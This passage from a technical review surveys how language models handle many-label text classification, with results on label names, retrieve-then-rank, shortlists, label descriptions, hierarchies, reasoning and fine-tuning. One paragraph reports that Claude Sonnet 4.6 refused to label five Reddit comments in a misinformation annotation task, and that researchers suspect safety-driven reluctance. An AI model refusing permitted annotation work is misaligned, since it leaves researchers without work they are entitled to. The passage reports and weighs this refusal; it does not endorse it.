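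VON behaves differently because of one line of code. LAYA's software gives the model each option's name followed by its definition, while VON's gives only the definition. Azizi and colleagues changed that line in both programs without retraining either model. Without names, LAYA scored 80.7% whatever the options were called. With names, VON's score fell to 22.8% when names and definitions disagreed. Names can therefore mislead both models when they are included in the input.

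Informative names can lower accuracy when the rule is only in the definition. On the support tickets, with both options fully defined, LAYA's accuracy rose from 74% to 89% when the options were called A and B instead of "escalate" and "hold". The same change helped two ordinary language models: Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters rose from 79% to 91%, and a Mistral model of the same size rose from 72% to 88%. Adding a sentence that told LAYA to ignore the names raised its accuracy by only 1.4 points.

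This tendency may be one reason why adding conventions to Jev's prompts helped so little, as Šuppa and Kopčan mention. If the model gives more weight to the name "Incitement to Violence" than to a sentence saying that the label also covers posts promoting hate groups, it will keep making the same mistake. But Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev, and relied on an earlier study for the finding that renaming Jev's options changes its answers. Their own tests used small models and mostly two options. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote out its answer on the tickets, changing the names to A and B gained only 2 points. The preference for names may therefore be weaker in models like GPT-5.4, which also write out their answers.

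In relation extraction, relation names are often too short to define the relations. Ma and colleagues point out that "mother" and "child" differ mainly in which of the two marked entities is the parent, and that "sport" hardly describes a relation. Christou and Tsoumakas gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only such names, without definitions, in their test.

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a large model is given only a label's name. Annotators sorted 900 Reddit comments on three false or misleading claims into belief, fact-check and other. The belief label covered more than the word suggests. For the claim that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California, it included outrage and anti-billionaire sentiment. For the claim that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach, it included ridicule and political humour,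 so a joke about Trump and bleach could count as belief.

The language models' prompts did not include these descriptions. In one version, the label for belief was "spreads misinformation". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored an F1 of only 0.17 on that class and a macro-F1 of 0.42 over all three classes. A RoBERTa encoder fine-tuned on the comments reached 0.62.

In another version, Lee and colleagues replaced the three labels with six narrower ones for each claim, such as "outrage" and "endorse" for the water claim, and converted the answers back into the three classes. Sonnet's macro-F1 on the water comments rose from 0.38 to 0.65. Averaged over the three claims, it rose from 0.42 to 0.57, which closed about three quarters of the gap to RoBERTa. But the researchers wrote the new labels after reading the annotated comments, which were also the test items, so the gain is probably larger than a user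 could expect on new data. The new labels did not help every model. With these labels, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored only 0.09 on belief for the water comments.

Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low score on belief partly to safety training, which they think makes the model reluctant to accuse someone of spreading misinformation. Sonnet refused to label five of the 900 comments, but that is too few to explain an F1 of 0.17, and an older Claude model labelled those five instead. Sonnet may have been reluctant more generally, but the mismatch between the label and the annotators' definition explains the low score at least as well, since Sonnet improved most on the claim where a new label named the outrage that the annotators had counted as belief.

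The annotators agreed on 83% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.75. About 78% of their disagreements involved the leftover class, "other". If disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, two thirds would involve "other", so people found it only somewhat harder than the rest.

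## What can be gained without retraining the model?

Methods that don't change the model's weights can recover most of the shortfall on some tasks and almost none on others. On a catalogue of 351 product categories, giving the model a shortlist of likely labels and written rules for telling similar ones apart closed about 70% of the gap between a prompted model and a fine-tuned encoder. On 100 types of contract clause and 134 areas of research, the same method closed less than 10% of the gap. Prompts that include labelled examples similar to the item being classified have matched trained classifiers on some tasks, but someone has to label those examples first.

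### One job advert, 13,900 skill codes

ESCO, the European Commission's catalogue of skills and occupations, has about 13,900 entries, and recruitment software uses it to describe what a job requires. Listing every entry would make a prompt very long, so developers usually use retrieve-then-rank, in which a search step shortens the label list before a language model chooses from it.

*In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this kind called Infer-Retrieve-Rank. One real advert includes the sentence "Can you motivate and set the direction for your employees?" The ESCO skills named below are real, but the model's guesses are invented.

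1. **Infer.** A language model reads the sentence and writes down the skills it thinks the sentence mentions, without seeing the catalogue. It might write "team leadership" and "staff motivation".
2. **Retrieve.** An encoder turns each guess and each ESCO entry into a list of numbers, and a program ranks the entries by their similarity to the closest guess. Entries near the top might include "lead others", "supervise staff", "guide staff" and "manage zoo staff".
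3. **Rank.** A second language model gets the sentence and the top entries, and picks the ten that fit best.

The first model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the second was GPT-4. Each processed a sentence in one call, and its input never included the whole catalogue.

A program selected the worked examples in the prompts. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered ten unlabelled training sentences, and the program kept the set of answers that worked best as examples on about 50 labelled sentences. The table shows how much each part contributed on one of the three sets of adverts. The score is nearly always the share of the correct codes that appear in the system's top ten, because few sentences have more than four correct codes.

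| System | Score | Labelled or synthetic training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the advert sentence itself | 36.8 | 0 |
| Search with Llama's guesses, no worked examples | 30.7 | 0 |
| Search with Llama's guesses, selected examples | 52.6 | about 50 |
| The same, then GPT-4 ranks, no worked examples | 66.5 | about 50 |
| The same, then GPT-4 ranks, selected examples | 65.8 | about 50 |
| Fine-tuned search | 56.0 | about 138,000 |
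| Fine-tuned search, then GPT-4 ranks | 61.0 | about 555,000 |

Searching with Llama's unguided guesses worked worse than searching with the raw sentence, presumably because the guesses did not resemble ESCO's wording. Giving Llama examples of suitable guesses fixed this, and ranking added about another 13 points.

The method did much worse on a fourth dataset, where the task is to pick from about 24,300 standard terms the drug reactions that a biomedical paper describes. It scored 27.7, while a model fine-tuned on 11,500 papers scored 46.8. Half of the papers are longer than 20,000 characters, and deciding which reactions count takes medical knowledge.

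The newest comparison on ESCO comes from a 2026 challenge in which 39 participants made 154 valid submissions. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) describes the challenge and changes how such systems are scored. Older answer keys mark a few codes per sentence as correct and treat all the others as equally wrong. Veys and colleagues had a language model grade the 2,000 most similar codes for each query from 0 to 4, using up to four yes/no questions per code. On the four sets of advert sentences, 16 to 28 codes per sentence were at least reasonable recommendations, so some of the answers that counted against Infer-Retrieve-Rank in 2024 were probably acceptable.

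The challenge score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system puts the higher-graded codes near the top of its first 100. The winner scored 0.846 with twelve search methods and several fine-tuned ranking models. A system that used Claude to rank the top 200 search results, without training any model, scored 0.811 and came eleventh. A 109-million-parameter encoder trained for the task scored 0.629. At least 27 of the 33 systems with adequate documentation retrieved codes and then ranked them.

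The comparison may favour systems that rank with language models, because a language model also assigned the grades. A human expert graded 280 of the pairs without seeing the model's grades and agreed with them fairly well (weighted kappa 0.69), which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

### When the right label is not on the shortlist

A model that chooses from a shortlist cannot choose a label that the search left out. For tasks with one right label per item:

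accuracy = share of items with the right label on the shortlist × share of those items where the model chooses it

If the right label is on the shortlist 90% of the time and the model chooses it in 80% of those cases, accuracy is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. A better model could choose correctly more often, but accuracy can't exceed 90% with that shortlist. A longer shortlist raises this limit, but it also adds plausible wrong labels, which tends to make the model choose correctly less often.

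In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) classified products from the Indian retailer Flipkart into 351 categories. An encoder found the ten categories closest to each product description, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose among them. The right category was on the shortlist for 86% of the products, and Qwen3 picked it for 84.5% of those, which implies an overall accuracy of 73%.

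They then ran the same system on labelled training data and recorded which categories it confused. For each category on the shortlist, the system now added the one that Qwen3 most often confused with it, which lengthened the shortlist to 18 categories on average. The shortlist now included the right category 98.1% of the time, but Qwen3 chose it in only 78.1% of those cases, so accuracy rose only to 77%. Plain search needed a shortlist of 50 categories to include the right one as often.

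A shortlist can also lower scores when the full list would fit in the prompt. A shortlist of ten lowered macro-F1 from 57.1 to 54.3 (out of 100) on the 100 types of contract clause, and from 56.6 to 53.4 on the 134 research areas. In both cases, the harm from labels that the search missed outweighed the benefit of a shorter list. On the 351 categories, a shortlist of ten raised macro-F1 from 65.5 to 66.7, and one of 20 raised it to 72.3.

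If an item has several right labels, the shortlist limits F1 instead. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a bad case of this. The study sorted European Union laws by subject, with a search step that shortlisted 32 of 100 subjects. The shortlist held only 31.2% of the correct labels. A model that chose every one of those and nothing else would have a precision of 1 and an F1 of

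2 × 0.312 ÷ (1 + 0.312) = 0.476

A random choice of 32 subjects would contain 32% of the correct labels on average, so the search was no better than chance. The same limit explains the near-zero scores Yock and colleagues found on injury codes.

Ranking cannot make up for a poor search. In the ESCO challenge, one participant used a 35-billion-parameter model to rank the results of a simple keyword search, and the score rose by 0.065 to only 0.289.

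A trained classifier can also supply the candidate labels. Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026), in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, trained small models on 8,552 short diagnoses in Russian to propose ten three-character ICD-10 codes for each new diagnosis. The ten included the right code 93% of the time. A 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, choosing from the ten, was right 80.4% of the time overall, or about 86% of the time when the list included the right code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.0% from memory, without a list. Three-character codes are much easier to remember than full billing codes, because there are fewer of them and each covers a group of conditions.

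Retrieve-then-rank helps with long label lists, but it doesn't help with opaque labels unless the search can use text that explains them. An encoder can match a job advert to the label "lead others", but a bare code like E2330 contains no descriptive text to match.

### Examples that show only part of the label set

A search step can also find labelled examples to put in the prompt. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) tested this on customer requests with 64, 77 and 150 possible intents. The models of the time could not fit one example of every intent plus several more into a prompt, so each prompt showed only the examples most similar to the request.

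The system starts with a pool of five or ten labelled requests per intent. An encoder finds the requests in the pool closest to the new one, usually 20 of them, and the prompt shows these with their labels. The model then writes a label freely, and the encoder matches what it wrote to the nearest label on the full list. (This also avoids the bias against long label names.)

The table shows accuracy in percent with a pool of ten examples per intent.

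| Method | Banking77 (77 intents) | HWU64 (64) | CLINC150 (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the label of the most similar example | 85.4 | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| DeBERTa encoder, trained on the pool | 88.4 | 86.9 | 95.1 |
| Llama 2, 7B, 20 examples in the prompt | 89.5 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2, 70B, as many examples as fit in 4,000 tokens | 92.1 | 91.7 | 98.2 |

Much of the accuracy comes from the search for similar examples. On Banking77, copying the label of the nearest example gives 85.4%, and the small Llama adds four points. Still, both Llama models did at least as well as an encoder trained on the same few examples, and the larger one did clearly better.

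Milios and colleagues then changed the examples in three ways to find out what information the models used. First, they replaced the intent names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on. This lowered accuracy on HWU64, but accuracy still rose as the prompt included more examples, so the models could learn what a label meant from examples alone. The names mattered much more on a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments.

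The second change kept the same labels in the prompt but swapped each example for a random one with the same label. This lowered accuracy on HWU64, so the models there used the similarity between the examples and the request, not only the shortlist of labels that the examples provided. It made almost no difference for the emotion labels. The third change shuffled the labels among the examples, and the models did worse, which shows that they relied on the pairing of text and label and not only on the format.

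The order of the examples also mattered. The models did best when the most similar example came last, next to the new request. On Banking77, reversing this order lowered the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter OPT from 85.7% to 73.6%, but lowered that of the 65-billion-parameter Llama by only about 3 points.

Retrieving similar labeled examples for the prompt addresses more of the causes than any other method that leaves the weights unchanged. It shortens the list of labels and shows the model how an unfamiliar task is done, as recasting the task as multiple choice also does by other means. The examples also show what opaque labels mean and how the annotators used them. But the method fails on leftover classes. The emotion data, for example, has a "neutral" class for comments without emotion, which have little in common. "Neutral" was among the three most frequent labels in the retrieved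 examples for only 9% of the 1,605 neutral test comments.

Newer models have not made labelled examples redundant. *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without examples in October 2026, scored 86.0% on Banking77. Copying the label of the nearest example scored about the same in 2023, and Llama 2 with a full prompt scored 6 points higher. Banking77 has been public since 2020, so all of these models may have seen some of it in pretraining.

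### Writing down what the labels mean

Without labelled examples, a developer can still describe the labels. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write the descriptions, working only from the list of labels and a short account of the task. It wrote three things:

- a definition of each label;
- keywords for each label, for use in the search only;
- rules for telling similar labels apart, for instance that work on algorithms and software belongs under Computer Science and work on circuits under Electrical Engineering.

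A much smaller model then classifies the texts. For each text, one search ranks the labels by how similar their definitions are to it, and another ranks them by matching words. The system combines the two rankings with this formula, in which c and λ are constants:

score = 1 ÷ (c + rank by meaning) + λ ÷ (c + rank by words)

For example, with c = 60 and λ = 1, a label ranked fifth in both rankings scores 0.031, while one ranked first in one and fortieth in the other scores 0.026. The formula therefore favours labels that do fairly well in both. The small model gets the 15 best labels with their definitions, plus the five most relevant rules about pairs of these labels.

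On Banking77, the right label was among the 15 for 97% of the requests. The table shows accuracy in percent for two small models.

| What the prompt contained | Qwen3.5, 4B | Ministral 3, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 label names | 68.8 | 61.2 |
| All 77 names with definitions | 73.0 | 65.9 |
| 15 labels with definitions | 77.1 | 67.8 |
| 15 labels with definitions, and five rules | 77.5 | 73.4 |

The descriptions and the shortlist together added 9 points for Qwen and 12 for the weaker Ministral. The rules did little for Qwen, and five random rules were slightly worse than none (76.7%). Most remaining errors are wrong choices from the shortlist, since it missed the right label for only 3% of requests.

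Even so, the small models stayed well below the 86.0% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored by itself. But the small Qwen cost only about $0.06 per thousand requests, after a one-time $3.40 for the descriptions, compared with $4.11 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The method mainly passes a large model's knowledge of ordinary words to a small one, so a large model would probably gain less from it.

Wu and colleagues also report that their method generally beat using retrieved examples, but their retrieval baseline looks weak. It scored 75.3% on Banking77 with Qwen. In 2023, Milios and colleagues got 89.5% with an older 7-billion-parameter model, and 85.4% by copying the label of the nearest example without a language model.

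Descriptions should help most with opaque labels, but the labels in these datasets are all ordinary phrases, such as "card payment fee charged". GPT-5.6 Sol also could not describe the annotators' unstated conventions, because it was given only the label names. MADE has opaque codes, but Agarwal and colleagues never tested its prompts without the definitions.

Label descriptions are worth using if an organisation already publishes them. Veys and colleagues read the code of 13 systems in the ESCO challenge and found that 12 used ESCO's descriptions of skills and nine used its alternative names. Some ESCO names are misleading without their descriptions. "Guide staff" looks like a good match for the advert about motivating employees, but its description concerns keeping a team informed about the rules on grants. An Infer-Retrieve-Rank prompt lists only the names, so it did not give GPT-4 this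 information.

Rules can also come from a model's own mistakes, so they can reflect conventions. For each training product that Qwen3 had misclassified, Gupta and colleagues asked a language model which signals in the text pointed to the right category. The model then condensed its answers for each pair of confused categories into one rule. The three researchers checked 50 of the rules and accepted 87% on average. On the Flipkart products, the rules raised the share of correct choices from 78.1% to 82.9% when the right category was on the shortlist.

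The table gives macro-F1 for this system, which combines a shortlist, the added confusable labels and the rules, next to a fine-tuned encoder.

| Dataset | Labels | Qwen3, all labels in the prompt | Qwen3, shortlist and rules | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 100 | 57.1 | 58.9 | 78.1 |
| Research areas | 134 | 56.6 | 57.7 | 80.4 |
| Flipkart products | 351 | 65.5 | 76.7 | 81.7 |

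The system closed 69% of the gap on the products, 9% on the contract clauses and 5% on the research areas. Long lists were evidently a large part of the problem only for the products. On the other two datasets, rules drawn from thousands of real mistakes still left a gap of about 20 points, so what RoBERTa learned there is hard to express as rules about pairs of labels. Gupta and colleagues tested no model larger than Qwen3-32B against the encoders, and a stronger model might make better use of the rules.

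The prompts also grew from about 1,300 tokens to 7,100 on the products and from 1,400 to 10,100 on the research areas, and the typical response took two to three times as long. Writing the rules took between 3 and 16 million tokens per dataset.

The encoder also needs enough data. When Gupta and colleagues kept only a tenth of the product training data, about three examples per category, RoBERTa's score fell to 31.8. Their system drew its rules from the same small sample and still scored 70.2.

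### Asking level by level

Many large label sets are hierarchies, so a model can choose a broad group first and then a label within it, which keeps each list of options short. But a wrong choice at the top makes every later choice wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time at each of three levels is right about all three only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time.

Yoshimura and Kashima (2025), in *Hierarchical Text Classification Using Black Box Large Language Models*, tested three kinds of prompt on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. One dataset contains research abstracts classified into 7 fields and 136 areas within those fields. The first prompt asked for one of the 136 areas directly. The second also asked for one answer but wrote each option as a full path, such as "Medical Sciences > Alzheimer's Disease". The third asked for the field, then for an area within the chosen field.

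The direct question did best overall, choosing the right area for 44.0% of the abstracts. When the field was right, the level-by-level prompt chose the right area more often than either of the other prompts, 66.5% of the time in its best setting. But since its overall score was no higher than 44.0%, it got the field right at most 66% of the time in that setting (0.440 ÷ 0.665). The direct question got the field right 71.3% of the time, counting the field that the chosen area belongs to. An area like Alzheimer's disease may be easier to recognise in an abstract than a field like medical sciences. A classifier trained on 1,250 examples beat every prompt, with 57.1% for areas and 82.6% for fields.

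On Amazon reviews sorted into 6, then 62, then 309 product categories, the prompts tended to do better than the trained classifier, especially the one with full paths. The classifier again had 1,250 training examples, only about four for each of the 309 categories. The full paths made the prompts much longer and therefore more expensive.

One way to limit early mistakes is to keep several branches open. In the Russian diagnosis system, a classifier predicts the first letter of the code correctly 77.5% of the time. The shortlist of ten codes contains the right one 93% of the time, so it must include codes that begin with letters other than the predicted one. Another way is to verify each choice before going on. *HCRE* (2026) describes a model that does this at every level of a tree of relations as it extracts relations between entities in different documents.

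Asking the model to choose a label in stages helps only with long lists. It can worsen the problems caused by opaque or overlapping labels, because the broad groups at the top are often the vaguest labels in the set. A hierarchy can also be useless as a source of extra clues. Few of the ESCO systems used the catalogue's structure, and the winning team disabled its features for skill attributes after they added only 0.0014 to the score.

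### Reasoning before answering

A model can also write out its reasoning before giving a label. Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested this on five classification tasks: news topics, question types, film review sentiment, irony and sarcasm. They ran four small and five large models without worked examples and repeated each run five times. They compared a baseline of direct answers with methods ranging from a single chain of reasoning to exploring many lines of thought as a tree or network.

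Using a single reasoning chain, or a vote among several, usually raised the large models' scores by 1 to 3 points. The table shows DeepSeek-V3.2 on four news topics. The last column is an estimate based on Guo and colleagues' efficiency figures, which are F1 divided by the number of tokens.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Tokens compared with a direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 81.5 | 1× |
| One chain of reasoning | 84.4 | about 5× |
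| Long reasoning | 86.3 | about 12× |
| Vote among several chains | 85.1 | about 25× |
| Network of reasoning steps | 80.2 | about 50× |
| Tree search | 65.4 | about 80× |

Stronger models gained less. For GPT-5.2, a single chain of reasoning lowered the score on news topics from 87.9 to 86.7 and used about 2.6 times as many tokens. On six types of question, long reasoning raised the score from 92.6 to 94.1 and used about 3.5 times as many tokens.

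Reasoning helped more with irony and sarcasm, where the literal meaning misleads. GPT-5.2 rose from 75.0 to 79.4 on sarcasm with long reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 32.0 to 67.7 with a tree search, but much of that gain probably came from correcting a bias. Its direct answers were right only 32% of the time on a yes-or-no question, worse than chance, presumably because it called nearly everything sarcastic.

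None of these tasks has more than six labels, so the results are weak evidence about choosing among dozens or hundreds. Reasoning can give a model room to work through an unfamiliar task and compare a text with several definitions before it commits to a label, but it does not shorten a list of labels or explain an opaque code. It may help more when there are many labels to compare, as the gains from reasoning on MADE suggest. Nobody has reported how much it would help GPT-5.4 on relation extraction, where the prompts gave the model only label names.

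## What does training on the task add?

Fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled examples can make up nearly all of the shortfall when there are few labels. In a 2026 comparison, an open model with 27 billion parameters closed a median 97% of the gap to the published methods after training on 500 examples, but 12 of the 13 tests had nine labels or fewer. Training on other extraction tasks also improves a model's scores on label sets it has never seen, though they stay far below its scores on familiar ones.

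### Five hundred labels on 13 tests

After replacing the models in 24 papers with Jev, Šuppa and Kopčan tested how much labelled examples would add. They took 11 test sets on which Jev had scored below the published method. One of these contains student essays with separate marks for content, organisation and language, so it counts as three tests, which makes 13. They measured each method by the share of the gap that it closed:

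share closed = (method's score − plain-prompt score) ÷ (published score − plain-prompt score)

On detecting the stance of tweets, for example, Jev scored 60.7 with a plain prompt, the published method scored 81.2, and a fine-tuned Qwen model scored 79.5. Fine-tuning therefore closed 18.8 points of the 20.5-point gap, or 92%. A share above 100% means the method beat the published one.

| Method | Median share of the gap closed | Tests on which it reached the published score | Median cost of building it |
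|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration of Jev | 23% | 0 of 13 | $0.04 |
| Optimised questions for Jev | 72% | 3 of 13 | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 | 0.37 GPU-hours |
| LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 6 of 13 | 1.03 GPU-hours |

A method counted as reaching the published score if its score was higher or at most half a point lower. Besides the 500 labels, every method except calibration used 376 to 1,000 labelled validation examples to select which version to test, for a total of 876 to 1,500 labels per test.

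### Calibration and better questions

Calibration corrects how readily the model picks each label, without changing the prompt or the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that Jev gives a tweet probabilities of 0.48 for "against", 0.40 for "neutral" and 0.12 for "for". If the training examples show that annotators chose "neutral" much more often than Jev does, calibration might multiply the probability of "neutral" by 1.5, which raises it to 0.60 and changes the answer to "neutral". Calibration needs only a few examples because it fits just one number per label. It closed 22% of the gap with 100 labelled examples and 23% with 400.

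How much calibration helps depends on the task. On one of the two tests about the order of events in news articles, it raised Jev's score from 72.3 to 79.7, closing 68% of the gap to the published 83.2. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it closed only 8% of the gap. Calibration can't help when Jev gives the same probabilities to two items that the annotators labelled differently.

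Optimised questions go further by changing what the model is asked. The search works like this:

1. A language model writes variants of the plain question. Some change the wording, and others change the form, for instance from a list of options to a yes/no question.
2. Jev answers every variant for 400 of the training examples.
3. For each variant, a program fits a logistic regression that predicts the annotators' label from Jev's probabilities. The variant's score is how well these predictions do on examples left out of the fitting.
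4. The language model sees the four best variants and eight of the worst mistakes, and proposes 20 new variants. This repeats for four rounds.
5. The best questions and combinations of questions go to the validation examples. A candidate must gain at least one point there to be kept.

A question to Jev can also include eight labelled examples similar to the item. In one run of the search, the selected questions included such examples on 6 of the 13 tests.

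The third step matters most. Suppose Jev gives "neutral" a probability of about 0.3 on tweets that annotators called neutral and about 0.1 on all others. Jev never picks "neutral", so a search that uses only Jev's chosen label would discard the question. A logistic regression can learn that 0.3 is high for this label, which makes the question useful.

GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, uses the chosen label. Šuppa and Kopčan ran it in its standard form on eight tests, where its two versions closed 35% and 40% of the gap, compared with 72% for their own search. When they let GEPA show labelled examples and calibrate before scoring, it closed 66%, and its difference from their search was not statistically significant. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from how the method uses the labels, and little from the details of the search.

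The difference between the encoder and optimised questions is smaller than their scores of 59% and 72% suggest. Encoder training was unstable on one test, where the score ranged from 23 to 42 depending on the random starting point. On the other 12 tests, the two methods were equivalent to within two points on average.

### Changing under 1% as many numbers

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a large model while training only a small number of new weights. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

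new matrix = W + s × B × A

Here s is a constant. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. Šuppa and Kopčan used a rank of 16, so B would have 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A would have 16 rows and 4,000 columns. Training would then adjust 128,000 numbers, 0.8% as many as W holds.

Each training example was a question with its options, and training raised the probability of the token that stands for the right option. The model was updated fewer than 100 times, using 500 examples in batches of 16 and up to three passes through the data. Training took about an hour on an H100, a high-end processor, and used up to 56 gigabytes of its memory.

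Fine-tuning produced gains that better prompts had not. Without it, Qwen3.8-27B closed 65% of the gap when it answered the questions the search had found for Jev. On a test about why scientists had edited a sentence in a paper, it scored 71.6 with those questions and 81.7 after fine-tuning, while the published method scored 84.3.

The 97% probably overstates LoRA's performance somewhat. Its largest win was on a set of hate-speech posts, 70.0 against the published method's 64.0, but Šuppa and Kopčan had to reconstruct that test set, so the two scores come from different posts. Among the tests they did not have to reconstruct, a method trained on their 500 labels beat the published score on only one, by 0.2 points. They also ran LoRA only once per test.

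The results for the optimised questions may be too favourable, because Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search on eight of the tests while they could see the test results. To check for this, they fixed the method and ran it on five more tests, chosen by a rule. On these, the optimised questions again closed a median 72% of the gap, with a range from 33% to 106%, and LoRA closed a median 100%.

### Two to 19 labels

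The rule for choosing the five extra tests allowed up to 40 labels, but none of the 13 tests has more than 19. The label counts are 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 9, 9, 9 and 19. In the three tests with nine labels, the labels are essay marks from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, so the model places each essay on a scale rather than choosing among nine unrelated categories.

Only the set of 19 research fields resembles the tasks where models trail most, and the initial gap there was under four points. Calibration raised Jev from 52.9 to 53.7 and optimised questions raised it to 55.6, while LoRA reached 56.9, just above the published 56.7. Closing such a small gap on an unusually hard label set is weak evidence that 500 labels would close the 16-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the tuned Llama on TACRED.

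With more labels, a training set of the same size also has fewer examples of each. Spread evenly, 500 examples give 250 per label with two labels, 26 with 19 and 12 with 42. In a random 500 of MADE's device reports, a code would appear about four times on average, because each report has almost nine codes. But a code that occurs in less than 0.01% of reports would almost certainly not appear at all. Fine-tuned models still scored poorly on those codes after training on nearly 300,000 reports.

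### Training on other extraction tasks

Fine-tuning on the task itself recovers accuracy whatever caused the shortfall, so the improvement can't show that missing instruction data was the cause. Studies that train a model on other extraction tasks and then evaluate it on an unseen label set come closer to testing that explanation.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at this in *InstructUIE*. They converted 32 datasets for finding entities, relations and events into instructions that listed the allowed labels, and fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 on them. They also rewrote awkward label names, so that a database path for someone's birthplace became "place of birth". They added training tasks that covered parts of relation extraction, such as finding the two entities or naming the relation between them.

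The model's average F1 was 68.0 on eight relation datasets it had trained on. A version trained without two further datasets had to choose among five relations it had not seen, in a test repeated with five random selections of relations. It scored 39.6 and 35.2 on the two datasets, compared with 33.7 and 31.7 for the best earlier system and 10.0 and 13.1 for ChatGPT. All these scores are low partly because the model had to find the entities itself and get their exact boundaries right.

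However, ChatGPT beat InstructUIE on six of seven datasets when the entity types were unseen. A general model not known to have trained much on extraction can thus outperform a specialized model, which counts against a simple version of the coverage explanation unless ChatGPT's private training data contained many extraction examples.

Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner comparison in *GoLLIE*, training two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model on the same 12 extraction tasks, mostly from news and biomedicine. One version's prompts gave only the label names, while those for the other, GoLLIE, also included the annotators' guidelines and a few typical examples of each label. The prompts define each label as a Python class, with the guideline, where included, as a comment inside it. To keep GoLLIE from memorising the label sets, they shuffled the labels, dropped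 some at random, paraphrased the guidelines and sometimes replaced a label's name with a placeholder.

| | Tasks seen in training (12) | Unseen tasks (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 73.3 | 42.3 |
| With guidelines and examples | 73.0 | 55.3 |

The guidelines did not raise the score on tasks both models had trained on, presumably because the models had already learned the same rules from the labelled data. On the unseen tasks, the guidelines raised it by 13 points. About five of those points came from the typical examples, since the score fell to 49.9 without them. The gap between seen and unseen tasks shrank from 31 points to 18, although the two groups contain different datasets and may also differ in difficulty.

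The gains were largest for labels with misleading names. One dataset's "Media" label, for example, covers fictional characters and languages as well as films, books and songs, and F1 on it rose from 13.6 to 69.1. GoLLIE did little better than the other version on "miscellaneous" entities in texts about artificial intelligence, where F1 rose from 1.1 to 5.2. Prompted models also have trouble with such leftover classes.

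Training on extraction also taught GoLLIE habits that hurt its performance on new label sets. It often labelled political parties as organisations even when the prompt offered a separate label for parties, because its training data always labelled them that way. More extraction training does not help if it contradicts the new rules. Sainz and colleagues expected more varied training data to solve this problem.

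GoLLIE's training data included a modified form of TACRED, but none of its 17 unseen tests covered relation extraction. The closest test on unseen relations is in *MR-UIE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *MR-UIE* trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 first on ordinary extraction examples, then on examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and sound reasoning.

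MR-UIE averaged an F1 of 65.8 on four relation datasets from its training, and scored 63.5 on the one with the most relations (18). It was also tested on a dataset it was not trained on, IPRE, which is in Chinese and has 35 relations.

| Model | F1 on 35 unseen relations |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B, without extraction training | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 | 18.2 |
| YAYI-UIE, trained on extraction | 23.0 |
| MR-UIE, trained on extraction | 23.3 |
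| IEPILE, trained on extraction | 28.6 |

The first and fourth rows come close to a direct test of the coverage explanation. They compare nearly the same model with and without extraction tasks in its training, and adding those tasks raised the score by 23 points on relations the model had not seen. This supports the explanation, but the untrained model's score of 0.4 suggests that it failed at something basic, such as the output format, and learning the format may account for much of the gain. The trained models also remain far from useful on IPRE. The paper credits reasoning with helping on datasets with many labels, such as IPRE, yet the instruction-tuned IEPILE model scored five points higher than MR-UIE.

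Variety in the training data also seems to matter. In *LA-RL* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a single dataset of scientific relations raised its F1 on two unseen datasets by only about two points, from 0.338 to 0.355 on CoNLL04 and from 0.116 to 0.135 on a set of New York Times sentences. That fits the string-rewriting experiments, in which models needed hundreds of different rules before they could apply new ones, though the training method was different here too.

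No test in this line of work uses a large unseen label set. The largest has 35 relations, and the InstructUIE test has five. Christou and Tsoumakas, whose small models beat GPT-5.4 on relation benchmarks, do not claim that their models work outside the domains they trained on.

### Finding examples, or writing them

When a class has too few labelled examples, a large model can supply more for a smaller model to learn from, either by writing new ones or by searching unlabelled text for real ones.

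De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues (2025), in *GuideX*, took the first route, using a language model to invent sets of labels for a subject, write guidelines for them and produce labelled examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on these examples and tested it on seven benchmarks with unseen entity types. The model scored up to 7 F1 points higher than earlier methods that used no human-labelled data. Adding the synthetic data to human-labelled data raised F1 by nearly 2 points.

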